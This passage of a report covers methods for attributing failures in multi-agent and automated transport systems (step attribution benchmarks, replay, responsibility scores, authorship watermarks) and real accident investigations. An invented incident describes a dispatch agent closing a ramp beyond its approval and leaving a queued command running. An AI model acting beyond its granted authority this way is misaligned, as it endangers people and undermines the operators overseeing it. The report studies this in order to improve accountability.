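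Errors that agents make by themselves are a better test. Xu and Gao examined 55 such failures in another benchmark, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them, while the word classifier found it in only 20.0%. This is reasonable evidence that general models can now find the faulty step in about half of failures like these, although the sample is small.

Another shortcut is to always name the last step of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that this was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the sets of failures they examined. In their own collection of customer-service runs, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action after which success was impossible. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. By convention,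 the label for an omission goes at the point where the agent gave up.

Many control-room failures are also omissions. If nobody answers a serious alert for ten minutes, someone could have responded at any point in that time, so an investigator who has to name one decisive moment must also choose it by convention.

People with complete logs don't always agree either. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators independently marked the earliest point in each of 536 failures at which somebody could usefully have intervened. All three chose the same point in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but they suggest a second investigator would often pick a different step from the first.

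### Testing a suspected step by replay

An investigator can test a suspected step by restoring the system to its state just before that step, changing one action and letting the system run on. For the invented incident, this would mean starting a simulation at 07:44:00, leaving ramp B open and seeing when the ambulance arrives.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this method to score 13 recent models as investigators. The failures came from agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same step, and calculated:

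effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent failed because its email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a replacement email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

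The second set of replays matters because agents sometimes recover by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who tested a correction only once and saw the ambulance arrive on time could easily mistake a chance recovery for an effect of the correction.

Across 62 failures, the average effect was highest for Grok 4.7, at 51.3 points, and lowest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired, perhaps because these needed more than one correction.

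A successful repair does not show who was at fault. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step may prevent the wrong refund. Similarly, if the duty officer had rejected plan 1, the dispatch agent would presumably not have closed ramp B. The officer's approval therefore passes the replay test, although it never mentioned ramp B. To establish who exceeded their authority, the investigator still needs to know what the approval covered.

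Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes a version that needs no replacement action. The investigator has the same agent choose again at the suspected step many times and counts how often the outcome changes. Restarting early also makes the agent choose again at every later step, so a harmless early step can look important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference. So far Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

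### What an operator must store for a replay

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even with its randomness setting at zero. Shah explains that companies process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect rounding in the calculations. A replay therefore has to produce a distribution of outcomes, such as "late in 45 runs out of 50".

Luan and colleagues measured the problem. When they reran a failed task from the beginning, the same failure appeared 68.0% of the time. When they reconstructed the run from its recording up to a chosen point and only then let the agents continue, the figure rose to 80.8%. Their recording contains six things:

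S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

T is the task, s₀ the starting state and c the configuration. G is a graph of the dependencies between events, O is the order in which the events happened, and R contains every request to a model or tool and its reply. During reconstruction, the software returns the recorded replies instead of calling the models again, and it stops if a request differs from the recorded one.

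For a ramp closure, the operator would need the sensor readings, the positions of barriers and signals, the waiting commands, each agent's version and settings, and every reply from a model or device. The event records described earlier contain some of this, but an operator who designed them only to check rules would probably have left out the full starting state.

A replay can go wrong unnoticed if the saved state is missing a detail. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, then restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The replay differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had omitted the system's position in the random number sequence.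 Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 replays matched.

Before this correction, five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing replays with each other would not have revealed the fault. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the task's outcome was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who bases a finding on a replay report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. Courts and regulators could reasonably ask for the same figure.

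### Causal graphs and shared causes

A causal graph can reduce the number of steps that need testing. Each event is a point, and an arrow runs from one event to another that depended on it. Luan and colleagues build such a graph for every run, and *DeFA* (2026) uses dependencies between steps to guide a model's search. In the invented incident, the "responds to" column of the records gives the arrows for a simple graph. Following them back from the late command, C3, leads directly to the monitoring agent's detection without passing through the officer's approval. If no arrow is missing, the investigator can leave the approval out of the explanation for C3.

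An arrow in the graph shows only that one event could have influenced another. To calculate what would have happened if an event had gone differently, the investigator also needs a rule for how each event depends on the ones before it. A graph with these rules is a structural causal model.

Such models help when an outcome had more than one sufficient cause. Suppose C3 and the closure of ramp B would each have delayed the ambulance on its own. The usual test is whether the delay would have happened without the action. This test would clear both, because if the investigator removes either one, the other still delays the ambulance.

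Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action alone decided the outcome. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter already decides the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. For ramp B, the closure alone would decide the outcome if C3 didn't run, so k is 1 and the closure's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C3's degree is also 1/2.

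These scores can add up to more than 1. If the ambulance would have been late only when both things happened, each would score 1, because changing either one alone would have prevented the delay. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the actions could be added and averages how much each action adds to the chance of failure. These values add up to the total effect.

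| Case | Result of removing one action | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either action is enough | Ambulance still late | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both actions are needed | Ambulance on time | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Both measures are mathematically sound, so the choice between them depends on how the number will be used. An engineer can learn from a score of 1 that fixing either fault would have been enough, but an insurer dividing a bill needs shares that add up to the total.

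The scores also depend on what the investigator includes in the model. If the fog would have delayed the ambulance by itself too, adding it as a third sufficient cause lowers the scores for ramp B and C3 from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody's conduct has changed. Recording the outcome only as "late" leaves out the length of the delay, so equal scores would be misleading if ramp B would have delayed the ambulance by two minutes and C3 by nine.

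The score also does not depend on permission or care, so an authorised closure and an unauthorised one with the same effect get the same number. Chockler and Halpern's separate "degree of blame" takes account of what a person knew by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that person thought possible. Suppose the officer believed there was a one-in-ten chance that a command was waiting and, if one was, would have had a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for letting it run. The degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. This calculation requires the officer's own estimate of the chance, which no log contains.

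*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because people more readily call an unusual event a cause. An investigator would likewise treat an unapproved closure differently from routine fog. To apply the refinement, somebody has to decide what counts as normal in that control room. A numerical share of responsibility is best used to make such assumptions visible, and an investigator who reports one should list the events and alternatives behind it.

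### When only the text survives

Some investigators will have no usable log, only a plan or message copied into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to recover which agent wrote which part of such a text. In their method, implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose each possible next word. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but an auditor with the keys can measure it to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, and to identify the agent that wrote each part.

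With four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. Language models using only the text assigned less than 33% correctly.

Knowing who wrote a passage does not establish who caused the failure. In a separate test on Who&When, the researchers removed the agents' names from the logs, used the hidden signals to restore them, and asked a model which agent was responsible. The model was correct 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, depending on how it read the log, compared with at most 4.2% without the signals and 33% to 54% with the original names. The signals are a useful backup, but they provide only part of the benefit of an ordinary name field.

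The method cannot recover an approval, a barrier movement or the time of a takeover if these left no text. It can show the order of passages in the final document, but not which agents communicated with each other. Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that the method cannot check whether anyone followed a rule or repair an altered record. It also assumes that every agent honestly adds its signal, and heavy rewriting degrades the signal.

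In transport, the method would suit long texts such as emergency plans. A command like "close ramp B" is probably too short to carry a measurable pattern, and the method can't be applied to a speed-limit controller that writes no text.

### From office tasks to control rooms

An operator should expect worse results than these experiments report, for several reasons. Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, but in the invented incident the dispatch agent sent two commands in the same second, and a third was waiting when the officer took over. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps, while a busy control room could record thousands of events in an hour.

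Replay is also harder when the outcome depends on traffic, because an investigator can't return real traffic to exactly the same state, as they could with a simulated shop. They would have to use a traffic simulator, and any error in how it models queues would affect the finding. The officer can't be returned to 07:43:50 either, so a replay can test what would have happened if the officer had refused, but not how likely a refusal was.

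Failures may be easier to replay in transport, because many transport agents are smaller programs than language models and an operator can run them on its own equipment. Shah found that a model running alone on a local computer with fixed random settings replayed exactly. The speed-limit controllers near Nashville learned in a traffic simulator, so their developers already have much of what a replay needs.

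*POIROT* (2026) tests fault-finding in a medical team, which is closer to a control room because it mixes software, equipment and people. Any combination of the team's seven components may be at fault, which gives 128 possible answers, so a random guess is correct less than 0.8% of the time. In one planted fault, a diagnosis agent misreports how severe a patient's pain is, and in another a parent presses the team to hold sessions more often than the protocol allows. A transport version could include a faulty sensor, an agent that exceeds its approval and a manager who presses an officer to reopen a road.

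Operators should also be careful about using the same model to investigate accidents and to prevent them. Canale and Soulis had four models do both jobs on the same 62 failing runs. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average effect of 45.2 points when it analysed a finished run, but only 30.6 when it monitored the run live and could step in once. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two jobs.

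For now, these tools are best used to suggest several steps, with the important ones then tested against the physical evidence and, where possible, by replay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test equipment and surroundings, which in a control room would include the cameras and barrier motors, before blaming an agent. It also keeps the software's suggested cause separate from the finding that a person signs. An operator should store both so that a later reader can see where the investigator's finding differed from the software's suggestion.

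## What accident investigations could and could not establish

Accident investigators have no labelled answers to check their findings against, but they have traced failures through groups of people and software for decades. Their published reports show which of the five questions they could answer from the surviving records, and why they could not answer the rest.

Accident investigators' legal duties differ by country. Germany's air accident bureau (BFU) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) work to prevent future accidents without assigning blame. Chinese government investigation teams assign responsibility and recommend who should be punished. Their reports therefore usually have to state whether someone exceeded their authority, a question that BFU and NTSB reports can leave open.

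### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend when a collision is likely. TCAS generates these instructions without human input, which makes it an early example of an advisory transport agent.

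| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:12 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is at two o'clock. It is at ten o'clock. |
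| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide. |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) rests on unusually good evidence. Investigators recovered a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder from each aircraft and could read the Tupolev's TCAS computer, although the crash had destroyed the Boeing's. The Swiss air navigation company held the radio, radar and telephone records. BFU's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, line up events in the two cockpits, the controller's calls and the telephone system second by second in a unified log assembled by hand. Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) still began by building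 a more detailed timeline.

These records establish who triggered, decided on and executed each descent. The controller triggered the Tupolev's descent, and TCAS triggered the Boeing's. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in the right-hand seat replied that the controller was "guiding us down". A record of the control inputs alone would have shown the descent but not that anyone had questioned it.

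The Boeing's voice recorder also captured a clear handover. At 21:34:30 the copilot, who had been flying, gave control to the captain to go to the lavatory, and the captain confirmed it a second later. TCAS gave its first warning 11 seconds after that. The captain had to start the descent and monitor the radio alone, and the BFU thinks this partly explains why the crew took 23 seconds to tell Zurich about the descent.

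It is much harder to say whether the Tupolev's crew exceeded their authority. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, whereas the Boeing operator's manual told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and named them among the causes of the accident. The Tupolev's crew could not obey both the controller and TCAS, and no additional log field would have shown which instruction had priority.

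The documents were inconsistent about who commanded the Tupolev. The airline's papers named the pilot in the left-hand seat, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command, but presented this as its opinion.

Three countries that took part in the investigation published objections, mostly about causes. Switzerland wanted BFU to add that the Tupolev had descended below 35,000 feet, the level the controller had assigned. It was 110 feet below that level when it collided. Russia argued that the controller's mistake about two o'clock had contributed to the Tupolev crew's wrong decision, and that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's instructions and could have avoided the collision. The timeline weakens the first argument, since the Tupolev's TCAS had issued a climb instruction 16 seconds before the controller made that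 mistake. The mistake may help explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they started. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the failings of the Zurich centre's management.

### What nobody recorded in the Zurich control room

The BFU knew less about what the controller had seen and heard. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations because the other had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system that night and had switched the radar displays to a fallback mode, in which the visual conflict alert did not work. The controller did not know this.

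The centre recorded the output of its main radar computer but not of the fallback display, so investigators knew where the aircraft were but could not replay exactly what was on the controller's screen. An audible conflict alarm was still available, and the computer issued it at 21:35:00, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The system did not record whether anyone had switched the alarm on. The only record of that was a tick on a daily checklist, and there was no recording of the room to show how loud the alarm was.

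BFU recommended recording background sound at controllers' workstations, as is done in cockpits. It also recommended equipment that could replay each controller's display with its settings.

The telephone records show that a warning failed to get through. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision and tried to call Zurich, where the main telephone system was off for maintenance. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen airport about another flight, over a faulty backup line. The main system was technically available again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, and four incoming calls went unanswered.

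Three additional colleagues were in the control room, including a manager who was there to support the controller. The controller did not know what any of the three was there to do. A duty roster can show who was present, but not whether the person in charge knew they could ask for help.

### An automatic train in Shaoxing

On 13 September 2025, an empty metro train running in fully automatic mode hit four cleaners in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province, killing three and seriously injuring the fourth. *绍兴市“9·13”轨道交通2号线列车撞击事故调查报告* (浙江省人民政府事故调查组, 2025), the provincial government's report, reaches a firm conclusion about authority. It draws on a replay of the train-control system, video and interviews.

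The cleaners had finished one parked train and had to walk to another on a second storage track. Station staff can protect people on the tracks by activating a switch that stops automatic trains within a zone and keeps others out.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:21:31 | Station staff activate protection for both storage tracks. |
| 23:22:04 | The dispatcher tells a train attendant to take the cleaners to the second train. |
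| 23:23:01 | The attendant follows the cleaners along the first storage track. They then walk round a wall onto the main line. |
| 23:24:05 | The dispatcher releases an automatic train on the main line. |
| 23:25:06 | An attendant on board that train sees people ahead. |
| 23:25:09 | Emergency braking begins. |
| 23:25:14 | The train hits the cleaners. |

The investigators could answer all five questions. A maintenance plan triggered the journey, the dispatcher decided to release the train, and the automatic system drove it. The attendant on board took over by pressing the emergency stop. The cleaners and the attendant walking with them had entered the main line without permission. The investigators found no violation by the dispatcher or the attendant on the train, and recommended referring the attendant who was with the cleaners to the judicial authorities.

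Some facts in the report complicate this answer. The official walking route was between 30 and 86 centimetres wide, with cables and spare rails along it. Staff had therefore got into the habit of asking for protection on the main line and walking there instead, but nobody asked for it that night. According to the report, the dispatcher's order gave the cleaners' destination, but the report mentions no route. The investigators recommended standard wording for orders. An order that named the route would have reminded everyone which tracks were protected.

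The report also gives no separate time for when the group stepped onto the main line. They had set off 64 seconds before the dispatcher released the train, so they may or may not have been on the line by then. If they were, a track sensor could have prevented the release; otherwise, it could only have helped to stop a moving train.

Some of the paper records were nearly worthless as evidence. Every new cleaner had scored 100 in the training tests, and some people had signed the training records for others. A hash chain would not detect such entries. The cleaning contract prohibited subcontracting, but the company that won it had passed the work to a second company, which hired workers through a third. The operator's records of who was working on its tracks were therefore less reliable than its records of trains.

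### A false display at Wenzhou

The Shaoxing train-control system was working correctly, so investigators could trust its replay. The signalling data were wrong at Wenzhou, also in Zhejiang, where one high-speed train ran into another on 23 July 2011, killing 40 people. Railway Gazette, a trade magazine, summarises the official report.

During a thunderstorm, a fuse failed in a signal assembly, which then wrongly showed a section of track as clear. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, had told the first train's driver to pass any red signals by sight at below 20 km/h. The faulty equipment brought that train to a stop, and its driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The control-centre display did not show the stationary train, so the dispatcher authorised the next train to proceed. After more than seven minutes, the first train moved and reappeared on the display.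 The dispatchers tried to warn the second driver, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

Recordings of calls between the drivers and the dispatcher helped to establish who had authorised what. But the dispatch records alone would have shown a proper order to enter an apparently empty section. Investigators had to examine the signalling equipment to explain why the section had appeared empty.

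A collision on Beijing's Changping Line in December 2023 started with a similar order. Caixin's *Snow and Human Error Caused Beijing Subway Collision, Investigation Finds* (2024) reports that a dispatcher cleared a train to depart before the congestion ahead was resolved, and 130 people suffered fractures. Investigators blamed mistakes by the dispatcher and a driver, as well as snow and poor preparation for it. This order and the earlier one might look the same in a command log. An investigator has to know what the dispatcher's screen showed, and whether it was accurate, to tell a misjudgement from a false display.

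At Wenzhou, workers buried the front of a train and other damaged parts in a pit within days, which made the physical evidence controversial. *温州7·23动车追尾之动态* (2011), a newspaper report, quotes an unnamed railway employee who said that the site had been too cramped for heavy equipment and that nobody had destroyed evidence. Critics replied that the damaged carriages were primary evidence and should have been preserved. *温州7·23动车追尾之深读* (2011) reports that the national investigation team had the vehicles still at the site moved to a nearby station for examination.

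The burial does not prove that anyone wanted to hide anything, and the investigators still found serious design flaws in the signalling. But they could not dispel the suspicion it caused, and the government added to that suspicion by publishing the report on 28 December, more than five weeks after the legal deadline. The government offered little explanation when the deadline passed, according to Associated Press (2015).

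The report held 54 people responsible, including a former railway minister, but most of them cannot have decided to send the second train.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's log.

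| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 seconds before | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
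| 0.02 seconds before | The driver turns the wheel, which disengages the software. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The driver brakes. |

Video of the crash could not have explained what the software did. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The driver received no alert when the pause began. The people who chose this design did so long before the crash.

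The log also shows that the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert because the software was preparing for a right turn on its planned route. Somebody with only the speed data might have thought the car was reacting to the pedestrian.

The driver took over 0.02 seconds before the crash. At 39 mph, a car covers only about 35 centimetres in that time, so the takeover could not have changed the outcome. A recorder with the one-second timestamps of UN Regulation 157 could have given the takeover and the collision the same timestamp. Uber's log was much finer, but because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB still could not tell whether the car had started to slow before the driver took control.

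The driver told investigators that their personal phone had been in a bag and that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The phone was out of view of the camera inside the car, but police obtained streaming companies' records showing that a television programme was playing on the driver's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The camera showed the driver looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads.

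An investigator with only one of these records might have doubted that the driver was watching the programme, since a programme can play without anyone watching and a driver can look down for many reasons. Together the records were convincing, partly because different organisations held them. The NTSB also compared Uber's data on the car's movement with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed.

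Investigators had much less evidence about Uber's supervision of its drivers. The company said managers occasionally checked video from inside the cars, but it kept a record only when they found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule on phones. Without the number of checks, nobody can tell whether phone use was rare or Uber seldom looked for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

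The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It also considered whether the car's original emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving, might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulations assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

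### Xiaomi's own timeline

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and three people died. The car had been using a driver-assistance feature that controlled its steering and speed under the driver's supervision. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data, which gave the public its first account of the last few seconds.

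According to Xiaomi, the system warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow the car from 116 km/h. The driver took over at 22:44:25, steering and braking, and the car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h.

Timestamps in whole seconds are too coarse for this sequence. If Xiaomi dropped the fractions, the driver could have taken over anywhere from almost immediately to nearly two seconds after the warning, and the time from warning to impact could have been anything from just over one second to almost five. With five seconds, an alert driver might have avoided the barrier or hit it much more slowly, but one second would have left practically no chance of either.

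Xiaomi also chose which entries to publish. It included earlier prompts for the driver to pay attention and hold the wheel, but not the time when the sensors first detected the barrier. Without that time, readers of Xiaomi's timeline can't tell whether the system detected the barrier late or detected it in time but warned the driver late. The Tempe log records that the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which shows that the software had been tracking the pedestrian long before it alerted the driver.

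Xiaomi said that it had given its data to the police, but that it could not yet determine whether the doors would have opened after the crash because it had not had access to the car. Xiaomi's timeline is useful evidence of when the driver took over, but it is the account of an interested party and can't replace an independent investigation.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company then owned by General Motors, had detailed records of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside to take control, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on the company's internal investigation, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled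 over instead of staying where it was.

Regulators did not get a full account at first. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise had tried to play the full video in its meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept them from seeing all of it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and later admitted to US prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

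What happened in the meetings might have been an accident caused by poor connections and poor judgement, but that can't explain the written reports. It would have helped if the regulators had received their own copy of the video on the first day. Digital signatures would not have helped, because even an unaltered video could leave regulators with a false impression. An operator should also keep a record of each disclosure, with the exact file, its length, the recipient and the time. With such a record, both sides could have checked what Cruise had handed over without relying on anyone's memory of a video call.

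### Waymo's cars in a power failure

In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) say in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* that the cars blocked main roads that emergency vehicles needed.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

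The power failure triggered the stops, but it is harder to establish who decided that a particular car should stay where it was. Waymo had decided earlier that cars should send requests to remote staff in such situations, the software sent one, and the staff had not yet answered. The total of 7,000 successful crossings does not show how each of these contributed when a car blocked a fire engine. An investigator would need to know when each request was sent, when it reached a person and when it was answered, as well as how many staff were on duty.

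Butt and colleagues use the incident to argue that systems can cause harm by interacting, even when each follows its own rules. A Waymo log might show that a car waited correctly for permission, and the power company's log might show a correct response to the fire. Neither would record that an ambulance was stuck behind the car. An investigator would have to combine these logs with the ambulance service's, and no single operator has the authority to demand all three.

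### The cases against the five questions

The table shows how far the published accounts answer each question.

| Case | Triggered | Decided | Executed | Took over | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in the Boeing, less clear in the control room | Disputed, because the rules conflicted |
| Shaoxing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though staff often used the main line |
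| Wenzhou | Yes | Yes | Yes | No takeover reported | Many people blamed, for different failings |
| Tempe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not whether the slowdown had begun | Driver broke the phone rule, extent of Uber's checks unknown |
| Xiaomi | Partly, first detection unpublished | Partly | Partly | Within about two seconds of the warning | No |
| Cruise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody in the car | Not the main issue, which was disclosure |
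| Waymo | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No |

Investigators could nearly always establish what the vehicles did. They had more trouble establishing what people saw and what they were allowed to do. The rules on agent logs also cover execution best, but they are weakest on takeover, whereas the investigations were weakest on authority.

Missing data played some part in most of these cases, but it was rarely data about the vehicle's movements. Investigators had no record of the controller's screen at Überlingen, the time the group reached the main line in Shaoxing, or the number of video checks at Uber. Recording vehicle speeds more often would not have filled any of these gaps.

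Unclear authority was decisive at Überlingen and a contributing factor in Shaoxing. In both cases, a sentence beforehand could have removed the doubt, by stating that TCAS has priority or by naming the walking route.

Differences between clocks caused surprisingly little trouble. The main text of the BFU report puts the Tupolev crew's first movement of the controls at 21:34:56, the same second as the instruction to climb, while its appendix puts the start of the descent two seconds earlier. By either time, the instructor had already told the pilot to descend. In Tempe, the order of the slowdown and the takeover was uncertain within the last fifth of a second before the crash, when neither could have prevented it. Xiaomi's times are a more serious problem, but because they are given only to the whole second, not because of poor synchronisation.

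Disclosure was clearly incomplete in the Cruise case in San Francisco. Some suspected that evidence had been destroyed at Wenzhou, but the available accounts don't confirm it. In Tempe, the driver's account conflicted with several records. Evidence held by someone outside the operator was valuable in Tempe and would have been in San Francisco. These cases suggest that an operator with a limited budget should prioritise recording what screens show and the exact terms of approvals, and giving an outsider a copy, over clocks accurate to the millisecond.

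### How the choice of cases affects the pattern

That ranking may partly reflect which accidents get a public report. Official investigators had time to reconcile clocks by hand. The BFU took almost 23 months and the NTSB 20, and both could call on specialists and manufacturers. An operator's safety officer with two days to investigate why an ambulance was late might find mismatched clocks the biggest obstacle.

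Severe accidents also leave more evidence. Wreckage, injuries and police records help fill gaps in a log, and public pressure makes it harder for a company to refuse access. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Few people outside Uber have heard of these incidents, while the fatal crash has a long public report. Reading only that report would give a poor idea of how the cars usually failed.

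The cases also omit accidents that good records or clear authority prevented. If a dispatcher refuses a train because the screen correctly shows people on the track, no government investigation follows. Case reports can therefore show that a particular gap in a record has mattered at least once, and how, but not how often it matters or how many accidents a better log would prevent.

An investigator's method affects the findings too. *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology re-analysis of the Wenzhou collision, deliberately looked beyond broken equipment and operators' mistakes and found problems in the safety culture across the railway ministry. Investigators can nearly always identify the person who gave the last order, but if they stop there they can miss these wider problems. They also know how the accident ended, which makes warnings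 look more obvious than they were to a controller relying on two screens and a faulty telephone.

None of these investigations examined an agent built on a language model. TCAS follows fixed logic, so Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, could simulate it and show that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed it. A language model is harder to replay, and the operators in these cases had no reason to keep the records needed to replay one. Even the best of these reports is therefore weak evidence that today's logs would be enough for such an agent.

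## How courts use the records, and who bears the blame

An accident investigator only has to explain what happened, but a court must also decide whether somebody has to pay compensation or face punishment. The answers to the five questions are only part of what it needs. In the invented incident, the dispatch agent exceeded its authority by closing ramp B, but nobody can sue or imprison an agent.

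### From a finding to liability

Suppose the patient in the late ambulance suffers brain damage and sues. To win a negligence claim in most legal systems, the patient must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than the law requires, and so caused harm that the law compensates. The operator's log could prove that the queued command, C3, sent traffic onto the ambulance's route at 07:49:42, but the court would also need medical evidence on whether the patient would have recovered if the ambulance had arrived nine minutes earlier.

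Each party may be liable for different reasons:

| Party | Usual basis of liability | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Person on duty | Negligence, workplace discipline, criminal charges in serious cases | What the screen showed, time available, terms of the approval |
| Operator | Its employees' negligence, and its own staffing, training and settings | Rosters, settings, standing orders, drills |
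| Supplier | A defective product, or breach of its contract with the operator | Software version, tests, earlier fault reports |
| Transport authority | Special rules for public bodies, which often protect policy choices | Grants of power, risk assessments |

The patient would probably sue the operator rather than the duty officer, because an employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence and carries insurance. For the officer, dismissal or prosecution is a greater worry than being sued.

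A single setting could change who is liable for C3. If the supplier designed the agent so that a takeover doesn't cancel waiting commands, the patient may have a claim against the supplier for a defective product. If the agent normally cancels them and the operator had switched that function off, the operator is the more likely defendant. An investigator can't tell these cases apart if the operator kept records of the commands but not of the settings.

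### The EU's new product liability rules

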